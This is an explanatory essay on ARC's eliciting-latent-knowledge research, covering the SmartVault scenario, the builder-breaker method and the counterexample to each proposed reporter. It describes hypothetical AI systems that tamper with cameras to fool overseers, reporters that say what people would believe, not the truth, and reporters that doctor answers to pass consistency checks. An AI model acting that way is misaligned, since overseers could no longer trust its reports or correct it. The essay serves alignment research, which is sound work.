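# Whether increasingly contrived counterexamples show progress on eliciting latent knowledge

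## Eliciting latent knowledge and the search for counterexamples

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer and humans cannot check it. In 2021 and 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and entrants to a prize contest proposed ways of training a model to do this, and ARC broke each proposal by describing a case in which it would fail. Breaking the repaired proposals took stranger cases, and people can disagree about whether that shows progress.

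### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with a toy scenario. An AI system runs the SmartVault, a building built to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the building's many sensors and actuators. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a model that takes in the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries those actions out. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage that model rates highly.

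Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so a person judging them has only the footage to go on. If a sequence swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, the footage looks fine and the person rates the sequence highly. More cameras would help up to a point, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them, but they think it dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. Even a person who visits the vault to check is a kind of sensor, and a capable enough system could incapacitate the visitor and write their report itself.

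The alternative starts from what the predictor must already have worked out. If it correctly forecasts that a tampered camera will show a diamond, then the tampering figures somewhere in the computation behind the forecast, and in that sense the predictor knows about it. The owner can reject the plan without learning how the tampering works if the predictor truthfully answers "no" to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

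To get such answers, researchers add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human language. The obvious way to train it is on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and visible. People label what happened, and researchers train the reporter to match the labels. They hope it will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI does things that nobody can follow.

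### Two reporters with the same score

The hope may fail because two very different reporters fit the labels equally well. The *direct translator* maps the predictor's beliefs into human concepts. The *human simulator* ignores most of those beliefs, picks out the footage and the actions, and answers with what a person would conclude from them. If asked whether the diamond is in the room, the direct translator would report whether the predictor believes it is there, while the human simulator would report whether a person would think so.

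| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Kind of case found in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

Training cannot distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator because both have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Let *v* be everything a person can see, namely the actions and the footage, including the predicted footage, and let *z* be the predictor's beliefs. For a given question, *H*(*v*) is the answer a person would give on seeing *v*, and *T*(*z*) is the answer obtained by translating the predictor's beliefs. People wrote the labels, so the labels are *H*(*v*). The human simulator outputs *H*(*v*), so it matches the labels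 by construction. The direct translator outputs *T*(*z*), which equals *H*(*v*) wherever people answer correctly. It also matches the labels, because the training set contains only cases that people understand.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator copies them and the direct translator does not. Christiano and colleagues mostly set these mistakes aside, because they see several plausible ways to reduce the error rate and think the problem is hard enough without labelling errors. With perfect labels, the loss gives no reason to prefer either reporter, and it is not obvious which one would be found by gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a model's parameters to lower its loss. That doubt is enough for ARC to reject the strategy.

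### The Bayes net as a test case

To say exactly what each reporter does, one needs some account of how the predictor works inside, and no one has such an account for future systems. Christiano and colleagues therefore stipulate one. They call such a stipulation a *test case*, meaning a hypothetical world described only in the details that affect whether the strategy works, such as how the predictor represents a diamond. A *counterexample* is a test case together with a bad reporter that the strategy could learn in it.

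In the report's standard test case, the predictor uses a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends probabilistically on the first. A variable may be general, such as whether the diamond is in the room, or detailed, such as the voltage on a wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the first part of the footage, computes the joint probability distribution of all the others given those values, and outputs the distribution over the second part of the footage. If it forecasts a diamond on screen because of a robber's tampering, the joint distribution must include the tampering. The people in the test case also reason with a Bayes net, but it differs from the predictor's.

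The direct translator is a set of functions that map the predictor's variables to the human net's variables. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at every point in space, while the human net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and sets the human variable to match, which fills in the human net with what a person should believe. The human simulator carries over only the variables for the footage and the actions and does the rest of its inference inside the human net, so it produces what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot specify the translating functions in general, or even say why such functions should exist, but they need only test cases in which the right translation is clear.

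"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" accepts that no neural network will actually be a tidy Bayes net. A real predictor would mix heuristics, correlations, deductions, learning on the fly and algorithms that no one has thought of. Under the paper's rules, a strategy must still work in this test case, however unlikely it is that a predictor works this way, because the case contains no contradiction and breaks no physical law. The paper also argues that a messy predictor would probably do something like inference in a Bayes net some of the time, and that it would be odd if a reporter that coped with realistic predictors failed on this simple one. Mess might change the model size at which a method breaks. As a caricature, the paper imagines a method that works up to a billion parameters in a clean Bayes net and up to a trillion in a realistic model. It does not expect mess to make an honest reporter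 easier to train.

Christiano had made a similar argument earlier in 2021, in the blog post *My research methodology*. He had not seen any alignment scheme that depended on complexity itself. He wrote that a bigger and messier model is more likely to have a given desirable property in some part, but less likely to have it in every part. He allowed that a scheme might succeed on simple cognition and fail on complex cognition, in which case he would start with the simple kind and move on. According to ARC's contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC also considers concrete cases other than Bayes nets, such as deduction from premises that a neural network generates.

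The appeal to the rules would justify any coherent predictor, however improbable. The appeal to realism is reasonably strong for a plain Bayes net, but it weakens as a breaker adds special properties to that net, as happened in later rounds.

### The builder–breaker game

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a *builder*, who proposes training strategies, and a *breaker*, who looks for cases where they fail. These are roles rather than people, and one researcher can play both. The SmartVault story so far amounts to one round:

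1. The builder proposes a training strategy. (Train the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently.)
2. The breaker proposes a test case. (The predictor and the humans use different Bayes nets.)
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that case. (The direct translator.)
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. (The human simulator.)
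5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible, by pressing the breaker for details and finding inconsistencies among them, or by showing that training would produce the desired reporter after all.

If the builder's argument succeeds, the breaker must find a new counterexample; otherwise the builder must find a new strategy, possibly a patched version of the old one. Before that, the builder often gets a chance to revise the desired reporter, for instance by borrowing an idea from the bad one. Most of this stays informal. The breaker starts by trying to rule out a whole family of strategies at once, and the builder fills in details only when the breaker has trouble doing so. As with an informal mathematical proof, vagueness is acceptable as long as it is always possible to be more precise if someone asks.

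Contesting a scenario can succeed, and Christiano had already done it with one of his own. In *My research methodology* he imagined an AI that models the world as a low-level simulation of atoms and reads its training data directly off the simulation. The scenario turned out to be incoherent, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world, and no computer can run a detailed physical simulation that includes the computer itself. But the original difficulty returned when Christiano replaced the full simulation with a model that takes heuristic shortcuts in places and is still lower-level than human concepts, or merely alien to them. Finding an inconsistency rules out one version of a scenario, but the breaker can still look for another.

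The builder may object that a counterexample is implausible, even though the likelihood of a test case is supposed to be irrelevant. The post suggests a way to reconcile these rules. Christiano accepts strange stories until one contradicts a clear assumption about reality that one might want to rely on, and then he wants the assumption stated. Replying to a commenter, he added that he saw no need to draw the line firmly. He did not mind if the most plausible remaining failure became less and less plausible over time, since the goal was to make it obviously and completely implausible. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski reads the ELK version of the game strictly, so that any counterexample is fair however improbable, but he notes that the game does not require this. A builder could argue for a probabilistic conclusion and state the assumptions that make a given counterexample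 unlikely.

The breaker also works under limits. Christiano and colleagues exclude reporters such as one that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana", because they think realistic regularisation (penalties and similar methods that favour some models over others during training) would prevent it. So the breaker has wide freedom to choose how the predictor works but much less to choose what the reporter learns. The builder needs a method in which training with the reporter takes about as much computation as training without it, and the finished model predicts about as well and runs about as fast.

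### Why ARC asks for the worst case

ARC thus rejects a strategy if it fails in any coherent test case, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues adopt this *worst-case standard* partly because they fear that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon after AI passes that level, and that the failure might be hard to study or foresee until the danger was close. They worry particularly about methods that depend on AI systems being unable to outsmart people. If progress is fast, there may be no time to find a replacement. They want a strategy that works however far developers scale up their models and whatever the models learn.

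They also think the worst case may be easier to work on, because a researcher can check many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. *My research methodology* makes this argument more fully. Most techniques for preventing what Christiano calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction, depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn and how that changes with scale. He wanted algorithms for which no one could tell a plausible story of such a failure. Thinking of one story is often easier than working out how an algorithm behaves in practice, and the story can use extreme toy cases, since the algorithm has to handle those too. He granted that this standard was much higher and perhaps impossible to meet. He guessed that the chance of finding a strategy that looked as if it worked was 25 to 50 per cent.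 The ELK report puts his odds that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible at all at perhaps 50 per cent.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris tries to separate the different reasons people have for assuming the worst. One is that an opponent is searching for the flaw in your plan, and another is that you want a solution general enough to work in many settings. He points out that cryptographers assume an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know this is usually false, because a scheme that survives the assumption also works in milder conditions. ARC's case for the worst-case standard seems to rest mostly on generality, since nobody is choosing the predictor's inner workings to defeat the reporter. An improbable counterexample is more worrying when an opponent is hunting for failures, because the opponent can make a rare failure likely. If the aim is generality,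 the failure stays rare, but it still gives the builder a reason to keep looking for a better design.

Some researchers doubt that the standard is workable. One commenter on Shlegeris's post expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, on which no learning method does well across all conceivable problems. Another replied that good prediction in the worst case is out of reach, but that low regret, which roughly means doing almost as well as the best available alternative, is a reasonable goal. ELK looks closer to the low-regret goal, because the reporter has to pass on only what the predictor already knows. A commenter on Demski's essay objected on more practical grounds that players of the game, by repeatedly assuming speculative dangers, end up exploring a "tiny and contorted" part of the space of solutions and lose touch with the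 real problem.

### What counts as a counterexample

To win the round, the breaker has to argue that the model gave a bad answer despite knowing better. A strange test case is not enough by itself. Christiano and colleagues break this requirement down into three conditions.

The model must understand the question. It can do this if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question clarifying the terms. For example, a model that can predict what people say about diamonds, and about things being "still in the room", has what it needs to understand "Is the diamond still in the room?"

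Its answer must also be unambiguously wrong. This usually means that the question is about something concrete and easy to grasp, and that the situation is a central example of its kind. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is a central example of undetectable robbery, while replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years is not. The breaker can still make the method of theft as exotic as they like. In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra explained that a robber may use technology beyond human comprehension as long as people can understand the outcome, which is that the diamond is gone.

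Finally, the model must know that its answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. For example, it might predict that the camera will show a diamond because it is about to install a convincing fake, yet deny installing the fake. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and do not expect one until someone solves the problem. They offer informal signs, such as a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and helps the model achieve low loss. Whether the model knows the fact is ultimately a human judgement. When readers pressed the point, ARC answered that it felt much more comfortable using its definitions to judge a particular counterexample than trying to state them formally, and that none of the existing counterexamples were close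 to borderline. It conceded that they might be flawed in ways it had not recognised.

Together, the conditions limit which parts of a counterexample can be strange. The predictor may be unlike anything anyone has built, and the theft may use unknown physics, but the question must be ordinary and the answer clearly a lie.

On the *progress reading*, the need for stranger counterexamples is evidence that the proposals were getting close to a solution. The *worst-case reading* is that a worst-case standard leads to stranger counterexamples whether or not a solution is close.

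## How each proposal in the 2021 report was broken, and what the break assumed

Whether the later breaks are evidence of progress depends partly on what each had to assume. Christiano and colleagues start with a baseline strategy of training on easy questions, then work through eight more. Three try to improve the training data, and five add a *regulariser*, a penalty meant to favour the direct translator. When ARC announced the work, it said the main contribution was these many approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard.

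### Better labels

The baseline failed because its labels recorded only what a person watching the footage would conclude. One repair is to have a trusted operator run the vault by hand, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and bases a plan on number 9. The observer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies the observer now gets this training question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

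But the observer would have understood the plan if the operator had explained it, since both people think with the same Bayes net. The breaker therefore replaces the human simulator with one that does the best inference it can in the human net and in effect checks all hundred vulnerabilities. This simulator misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so no training question separates the two reporters. Later a more capable AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that is not in the human net. No amount of inference in that net reveals the attack, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe. This break assumes that the predictor contains knowledge that people lack altogether, a modest assumption about a system more capable than its overseers.

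People could close the gap by learning more. AI assistants might run experiments, propose hypotheses and explain the results, and an operator who learned all this could tamper in ways that defeat inference in the old human net. Proposals such as debate and iterated amplification try to keep assistants safe by training them only on tasks that break down into parts small enough for a person to judge. As a large concession by the breaker, Christiano and colleagues simply assume that this works and that the assistants describe their findings honestly.

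The remaining objection is that science may take too much computation. Gradient descent changes the predictor in whatever way improves its forecasts, while science, as the report uses the word, makes only changes that people understand. The two are not guaranteed to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. For example, training a future version of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, to explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation than training it only to predict the fold. The builder is allowed only a little more computation than it takes to train the predictor alone, so the assistants could reach that limit before people had caught up. Training could then produce a reporter that does its best inference in the best human-understandable net possible within the limit. The report calls this only plausible. A footnote adds that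 a builder could undo the break with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

*Imitative generalisation* tries to be more efficient by searching directly over changes to the human net. It learns what people would predict after adopting a given change, then looks for the change that most improves their predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. Ideally, people come to understand transistors and still know what a diamond is. In the worst case, though, the best net has no node for "diamond" or "robber", or keeps the node but changes its meaning. People who adopted such a net could predict the footage very well but would not know how to label anything else.

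Christiano and colleagues call the remaining problem *ontology identification*, which means working out how the variables of an unfamiliar model correspond to human concepts. They often illustrate the mismatch with examples from physics, such as people who think in terms of solid objects and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms, but they consider such a clean difference unlikely. They worry most about messy models that people lack the words to describe. Their example is large language models, where people can recognise some of the internal computation but not a good deal of the rest.

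They do not think this makes the problem hopeless. Suppose aliens gave humanity a program that simulates our universe and the means to run it and watch the result. People might need tens of thousands of years to write such a program, but perhaps only a few to locate themselves in it, and the right correspondence might be obvious once they had it. Training cannot wait a few years for each model. So there may well be a correct translation that people could recognise, but no practical set of labels that identifies it. The builder therefore turns from the data to the reporter's structure. From here on, "human simulator" means a reporter that does its inference in the improved human net.

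### Simpler reporters

All five regularisers train the reporter to minimise *L* + λ*R*, where *L* is the loss on the training questions, *R* is the penalty and λ sets its strength. With perfect labels, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same *L*, so training favours whichever has the smaller *R*. The builder needs a penalty that is smaller for the direct translator with every possible predictor, so the breaker needs to find only one predictor for which it is larger.

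Penalizing complexity looks promising because the human simulator has to contain the whole human model, including the relationships among its concepts, and a procedure for doing inference in it. The direct translator needs only a function for each concept that finds it among the predictor's variables. The builder can widen this gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The direct translator then needs only one or two functions, while the human simulator still needs most of the human model to answer any question well.

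The human simulator's complexity depends only on how people think. The direct translator's complexity depends on the predictor and has no obvious upper limit, so the breaker makes the predictor's net very large. For example, a reporter might only have to count the people in a room. If one predictor models the room as rigid bodies, and later ones model it as molecules, then atoms, then fields, each added layer makes it more complex to find a person in the predictor's variables. Eventually the direct translator becomes more complex than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that the example is not very realistic and that physics has only so many layers. They expect other kinds of mismatch to have the same effect, and think it already plausible that translating the inner workings of existing deep learning models would be complex.

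A good predictor of the world must already contain a model of people. In a more realistic counterexample than the one in the 2021 report, a reporter trained alongside the predictor could reuse that model to simulate a person with little extra computation. Christiano had used this version in earlier writing. The 2021 report drops it because preventing the reuse does not solve the problem, since building a new model of people may still be simpler than translating. So the breaker sometimes chooses a failure that is harder to fix over the most likely one.

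To show that the argument still works when spelled out in detail, Christiano and colleagues move it to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the totals with a short catalogue of objects. Type A has size 4 and stays still, type D has size 5 and moves diagonally, and type E has size 13 and moves faster along a row or column. They use the labels Active and Stable for anything too confusing to classify, and they know a few rates, such as that Active regions emit a type D object on 2 per cent of steps.

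The predictor in this example has learned the real rules. It starts with a probability distribution over whole histories of the grid, rules out every history that contradicts the observed totals, and rescales the rest. What people call a D is a particular pattern of live cells. To find the probability that a D is at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there and then. The human simulator extracts the totals from each history, computes what a person would infer from them, and averages the person's answers.

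Christiano and colleagues assume that the incidental steps, such as extracting the totals, take little code. The direct translator's length then depends mainly on its list of cell patterns, which grows in proportion to the number of cells in them. The human simulator's length depends mainly on its catalogue of how objects behave, which grows more slowly because a far larger moving object still needs little more than an entry saying how it moves. If the objects are large enough, the direct translator is more complex than the human simulator (*D* > *S*), and the complexity penalty wrongly selects the simulator.

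This shows that the case is coherent, which is all the game requires, but it depends on patterns that have no description much shorter than a list of their cells. A builder could reply that a large pattern made of repeated parts is quick to describe, or that a few facts about an object's behaviour could specify it, leaving a search to find the cells. The second reply is close to a suggestion in an appendix that the reporter might define diamonds only as rare, hard and sparkly arrangements of matter. The search must still somehow exclude the human simulator, which also satisfies everything people believe about diamonds.

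### Faster reporters

Penalising running time may work better than penalising length, because the human simulator must do inference across the human net to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator can look the answer up in what the predictor has already computed.

The large predictor seems to defeat this idea too. In a net with 10^13 nodes, answering almost any question may require reading a great many of them, which takes time even if each node needs little. In its later list of the assumptions behind its breaks, ARC assumes more specifically that single nodes in the human net depend on a constant fraction of the predictor's net, so translation time grows in proportion to the predictor's size. The Game of Life is also a counterexample here, because the direct translator must match every cell to check for a pattern, so its time grows in proportion to the pattern's size. Human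 inference time grows more slowly, provided that people's observations become coarser as the objects get bigger.

But the human simulator no longer needs a fixed amount of computation. Since the operator round it has had to do the best inference it can, and inference can be arbitrarily hard. The direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, and this saving may grow as developers build larger models. So the breaker must also assume that inference in the human net is easy enough on the training questions.

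The human simulator's inference cannot be easy on every question. For example, anyone who tries to infer the original text of an encrypted message faces a prohibitively long search. This example doesn't help the builder, because the predictor cannot decrypt the message either, so the direct translator fails along with the human simulator. The builder needs a question whose answer the predictor has worked out and the labeller knows, but which the human simulator could answer only through a long search. Translating would also have to take less computation than any other shortcut that avoids the search.

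Nobody had found training questions that force hard inference, or shown that none exist. Christiano and colleagues write that this counterexample offers "much more hope" than all the earlier ones, and they leave the search for a clever dataset open. ARC made a slightly different assumption in its contest announcement: that a person posing questions cannot think of any that force hard inference, though an algorithm designer might find a trick for generating them. A partial success might also be enough for the builder. If the fastest reporter used direct translation as just one of its methods, Christiano and colleagues think that would deal with the hardest part, finding any training objective for which translating is useful. This break is a conjecture about what training questions can contain, and it is much weaker than the break of the complexity penalty.

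### Reading the predictor early

The predictor computes the predicted footage last, since no further computation is needed once it has a forecast. A reporter that depends on the predicted footage is suspect, because the direct translator should be able to answer using earlier variables that represent the diamond itself.

The builder can exploit this by letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read and penalizing it for all the computation needed to produce them. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could read only the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work without being penalized. Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and much later the picture tears. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human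 simulator needs the predictor to compute the footage to the end, because a person's answer depends on whether the picture tears.

The breaker considers what a reporter would do if each further variable took an extremely large amount of computation. Even a small chance of stopping early would then justify a long search for an argument that the answer is already settled. An honest reporter would stop and answer "yes" on finding an argument that the diamond will be safe. A bad one could stop on finding an argument that either the diamond will be safe or a person will believe that it is. In training, people answer only the questions they can judge correctly, so whenever they will believe that the diamond is safe, it is. The bad reporter is therefore just as accurate in training and will sometimes finish sooner.

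In one counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera so well that no clue will ever reach a person, then steals the diamond only if the theft will stay hidden. Once the tampering is complete, it is settled that a person will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. The bad reporter stops there and says that the diamond is safe. The break assumes a world in which human belief becomes predictable before the truth does. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the same kind of counterexample broke later proposals that let a reporter choose a small part of the predictor to read, because it may take fewer variables to determine what a person will believe than what is true.

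Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote that the SmartVault itself could act as the thief who tampers before deciding whether to steal, which makes the case less far-fetched than it may sound. The SmartVault's planner looks for actions that lead to good ratings, and this may be the only kind of tampering to which the reporter answers "yes". In that case the planner would search for this rare plan, so improbability is less reassuring in a plan than in a predictor, whose inner workings nobody selects. Direct translation is also half of this bad reporter's stopping rule, so the penalty has at least forced the reporter to contain what the builder was looking for.

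### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A direct translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the world. To tell whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether node 38 equals node 187, which works only if those nodes mean what the translator takes them to mean. If someone rearranged the predictor's net, the direct translator would produce gibberish, while the human simulator would still give sensible answers as long as it could find the footage and the actions. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors, for example by the logarithm of their number, on top of a penalty for complexity or time.

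Nobody can count all the predictors, so Christiano and colleagues estimate how hard it is to find a simple one that fits. For a candidate predictor θ, let *F*(θ) be its complexity plus a charge for any answers that look implausible to a person when the reporter reads θ. The penalty is

*F*(actual predictor) − *F*(best alternative) + complexity of the reporter.

If the reporter would work just as well with a very simple predictor, the difference between the first two terms is large. If it needs something close to the actual predictor, the difference is near zero. In effect, this penalizes the reporter for its own complexity and for whatever part of the predictor's complexity it fails to explain. The direct translator's parameters specify how human concepts appear in the predictor, so they also contain a good deal of information about the predictor. This could answer the earlier objection that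 translation is long.

The breaker replies with a human simulator that stores a description of one particular predictor. Before answering, it checks one random detail of that description against the predictor it is attached to. If the detail matches, it answers as a person would, and otherwise it outputs nonsense. This reporter works with only that predictor. The check takes hardly any extra time, so the only substantial addition to the simulator is the stored description.

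If *P* is the complexity of the predictor, the bad reporter has a complexity of roughly *S* + *P*, while the direct translator has a complexity of at least *D*. The breaker therefore needs *D* to be greater than *S* + *P*. But the complexity break made *D* large by making the predictor's net enormous, which would normally make its description enormous too. To avoid this, the breaker can assume a net that is huge to run but short to write down, because it applies the same few parameters over and over. Low-level physics works this way, since the vast number of atoms in a room all obey the same laws. So does the Game of Life, whose rules take up three lines however large the grid is. ARC later put the assumption in its strongest form, with a predictor whose description is simpler than the human net by an arbitrarily large margin.

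Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that is much simpler than the predictor the "apparently typical" case, and they think the penalty has significant promise there, but the break depends on the opposite case. The physics story also has a difficulty, because laws alone predict nothing. The predictor must know how the room starts out, including that it probably contains atoms arranged as people, and that means storing everything it knows about human psychology. Its description then looks much longer. Christiano and colleagues reply that both reporters capture how people respond to questions, so both explain that part of the predictor equally well and the comparison depends on the rest. They add that the starting conditions might have a simpler description, with people evolving later. They doubt that the objection rescues the strategy, but they say that the question "isn't completely settled".

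### Consistent stories

All the penalties so far depend on a reporter's structure or its running time on one situation at a time. The remaining penalty compares the reporter's answers across situations. A person might look at two cases with almost the same actions and footage, where tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. If the reporter mentions tampering only where it is obvious, it is probably simulating a person.

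Christiano and colleagues also work out a subtler check. A thief will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Across some set of plans, the SmartVault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping him and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera instead, so the diamond looks safe about 2 per cent of the time. Some of the plans have a harmless-looking feature *X*, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, which can corrupt nearby memory and so help to take over the camera. The predictor has learned this and gives tampering a 49 per cent chance when *X* is present. People can notice *X* but don't recognise the danger, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1 per cent. For plans with *X*, the predictor therefore gives the diamond a 50 per cent chance of looking safe, while people expect 2 per cent.

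The human simulator explains the predictor's predicted footage as a person would. When the diamond looks safe, a person gives tampering and a successful defence a probability of about 50% each. Across all plans with *X*, the diamond looks safe half of the time, so the simulator gives each explanation 50% × 50% = 25%. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage. The direct translator reports the predictor's beliefs, in which tampering and a successful defence are independent.

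| For plans with feature *X* | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Chance that the diamond is safe | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of both | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Chance of both if they were independent | about 6% | 0.5% |

Christiano and colleagues put the simulator's chance of both at 0.5 per cent, but that figure covers only plans in which the diamond looks safe, and their own method gives half that over all plans with *X*. The builder wants to penalise the gap between either number and 6 per cent. In a real vault the two events would not be quite independent, since the system might have resources for only one of them. The simulator would still show the stronger negative correlation whenever the predictor assigns a safe-looking diamond a higher probability than people do. Where people overestimate that probability, the correlation shifts the other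 way, so the builder would first compare the two forecasts to learn which direction to penalise.

Checks of this kind could make lying take a lot of computation. A bad reporter that treats each situation separately will eventually contradict itself. To avoid that, it must consider every other situation that might be compared with this one, and there are exponentially many if the builder picks them at random. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* compares this to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions powerful provers. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say with a reasonable amount of memory. Two provers who cannot communicate must agree beforehand on a story that holds up under any pair of questions, and in general they cannot find one even in exponential time. For many problems, they do best by telling the truth. The builder hopes to put the reporter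 in a similar position, where honest answers take the least computation.

The breaker answers with a reporter that starts from the human simulator's answers and then doctors them:

1. It looks for a feature *X* of the present situation that would make human simulation produce a suspicious correlation between two other facts, such as tampering and the diamond's safety.
2. It works out the direction of the correlation, which depends on whether people overestimate or underestimate what the footage will show when *X* is present.
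3. It shifts its answers about the two facts against that correlation, without changing the footage that they imply.
4. It repeats this for other features until the gain in consistency outweighs the loss from departing from human answers.

Most of this uses only the human net and takes little compute compared with a huge predictor. But working out the direction seems to require running the predictor on many situations to see where people go wrong, which would use the compute that the cheat is supposed to save.

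The breaker supplies an intermediate model, somewhat better than the human net and far smaller than the predictor. If its conclusion about an observation differs from the human net's, people are probably the ones in error. Christiano and colleagues give the human net size *N*, the intermediate model size 2*N* and the predictor size 10^12 × *N*. If compute is roughly proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model need about 2 × 10^6 × *N*. A direct translator that reads just 1 per cent of the predictor's net needs 10^10 × *N*, five thousand times as much.

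The intermediate model is hard to account for, because by this stage the human net already includes everything that AI-assisted science can teach people within the budget, yet a model only twice its size catches errors that people have missed. The earlier assumption that gradient descent can be more efficient than science makes this possible, since the extra knowledge may be easy to learn but hard to explain. But the breaker must now also assume that such knowledge exists in a convenient intermediate amount, enough to show where people are wrong using a tiny fraction of the predictor's compute.

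This is the least finished of the breaks. The report expects some cheat to exist because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, whereas choosing between consistent stories seems to need something more, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before. To argue that the cheat would be fast, it repeats its argument about the speed penalty, which it had already described as the more hopeful case. It calls the cheating procedure a rough sketch, says that a proper refutation would require writing out the checks and the cheat in full, and judges the argument "very far from watertight". It also says that some consistency check could quite possibly give direct translation a large advantage in computation.

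A footnote in the 2021 report suggests that doctored answers might score better than honest ones, because cheating can push correlations past zero in the direction the check rewards, and the truth may look inconsistent to people whose model of the world contains systematic mistakes. According to the footnote, it is very unclear whether this would be fatal. The round seems unresolved, because the builder has no check known to work and the breaker has no fully specified reporter.

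### The assumptions so far

ARC treated the assumptions as cumulative in its contest announcement. Entrants had to propose a new strategy that works in a world where all of them hold at once, or show that some are impossible or contradict one another. The table lists the assumptions that the 2021 breaks added, in the order they came up.

| Strategy | Bad reporter | What the break adds to the assumptions |
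|---|---|---|
| Train on easy questions | Says what a person would conclude from the footage | Predictor and people use different Bayes nets, and some tampering fools people |
| Use labels from a human operator | Does its best inference in the human net | The predictor contains knowledge that the human net lacks |
| Have AI assistants teach people | Does its best inference in the best human net that the budget allows | Gradient descent can acquire some knowledge more cheaply than science can |
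| Imitative generalisation | The same, because people cannot label anything beyond the footage | The best predictive net may discard human concepts |
| Penalise complexity | Human simulator | The predictor's net is so large that translation is more complex than simulating a person |
| Penalise computation | Human simulator | Translation takes longer the larger the net, and inference in the human net is easy enough on the training questions |
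| Penalise reliance on downstream variables | Stops once the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is | What people will believe can be settled before the truth is |
| Penalise fitting many predictors | Human simulator that gives nonsense unless it recognises the predictor | The very large net has a very short description |
| Penalise inconsistency across inputs | Human simulator that doctors its answers to look consistent | A cheap way to look consistent exists, for instance through an intermediate model that exposes human errors |

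## The 2022 prize and its rule about new assumptions

In January and February 2022, ARC ran a contest that used the list of assumptions as its entry requirement. To win a prize, a training strategy had to survive every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would need to "specify something new about the test case" to defeat it, as ARC put it. A strategy that failed only in a world ARC had not yet described could win without solving ELK, so ARC was in effect paying people to make it add another assumption.

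A proposal that met this standard earned $5,000. ARC reserved $50,000 for a proposal it had not already considered that either seemed sufficiently promising or required a new idea to break. It offered sums in between for promising ideas it already knew, and for entries that included new counterexamples or clarified the problem. If several people submitted similar ideas during the contest, ARC might post the idea with a counterexample, which later entries would also have to survive.

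ARC told entrants that, as the breaker, it would usually suppose that the model learns to do whatever minimises the training loss, even by deliberate strategy. The builder then had to explain why training would not realistically produce such a model, or why the approach would work anyway. ARC doubted that better data alone could solve the problem, so it was most interested in penalties that depend on a model's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

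Holden Karnofsky, who entered the contest while on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that it existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. A prize was therefore partly a reward for understanding the exercise well enough to take part.

### More sensors and more experiments

ARC's list also drew on counterexamples from outside the 2021 report. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (December 2021), Christiano answered several early suggestions. These relied on the hopes that some further sensor or experiment would expose tampering and that covert tampering would resemble tampering that people can see. Christiano accepted that these hopes might hold in practice. He claimed only that they could fail, and did not estimate how likely that was.

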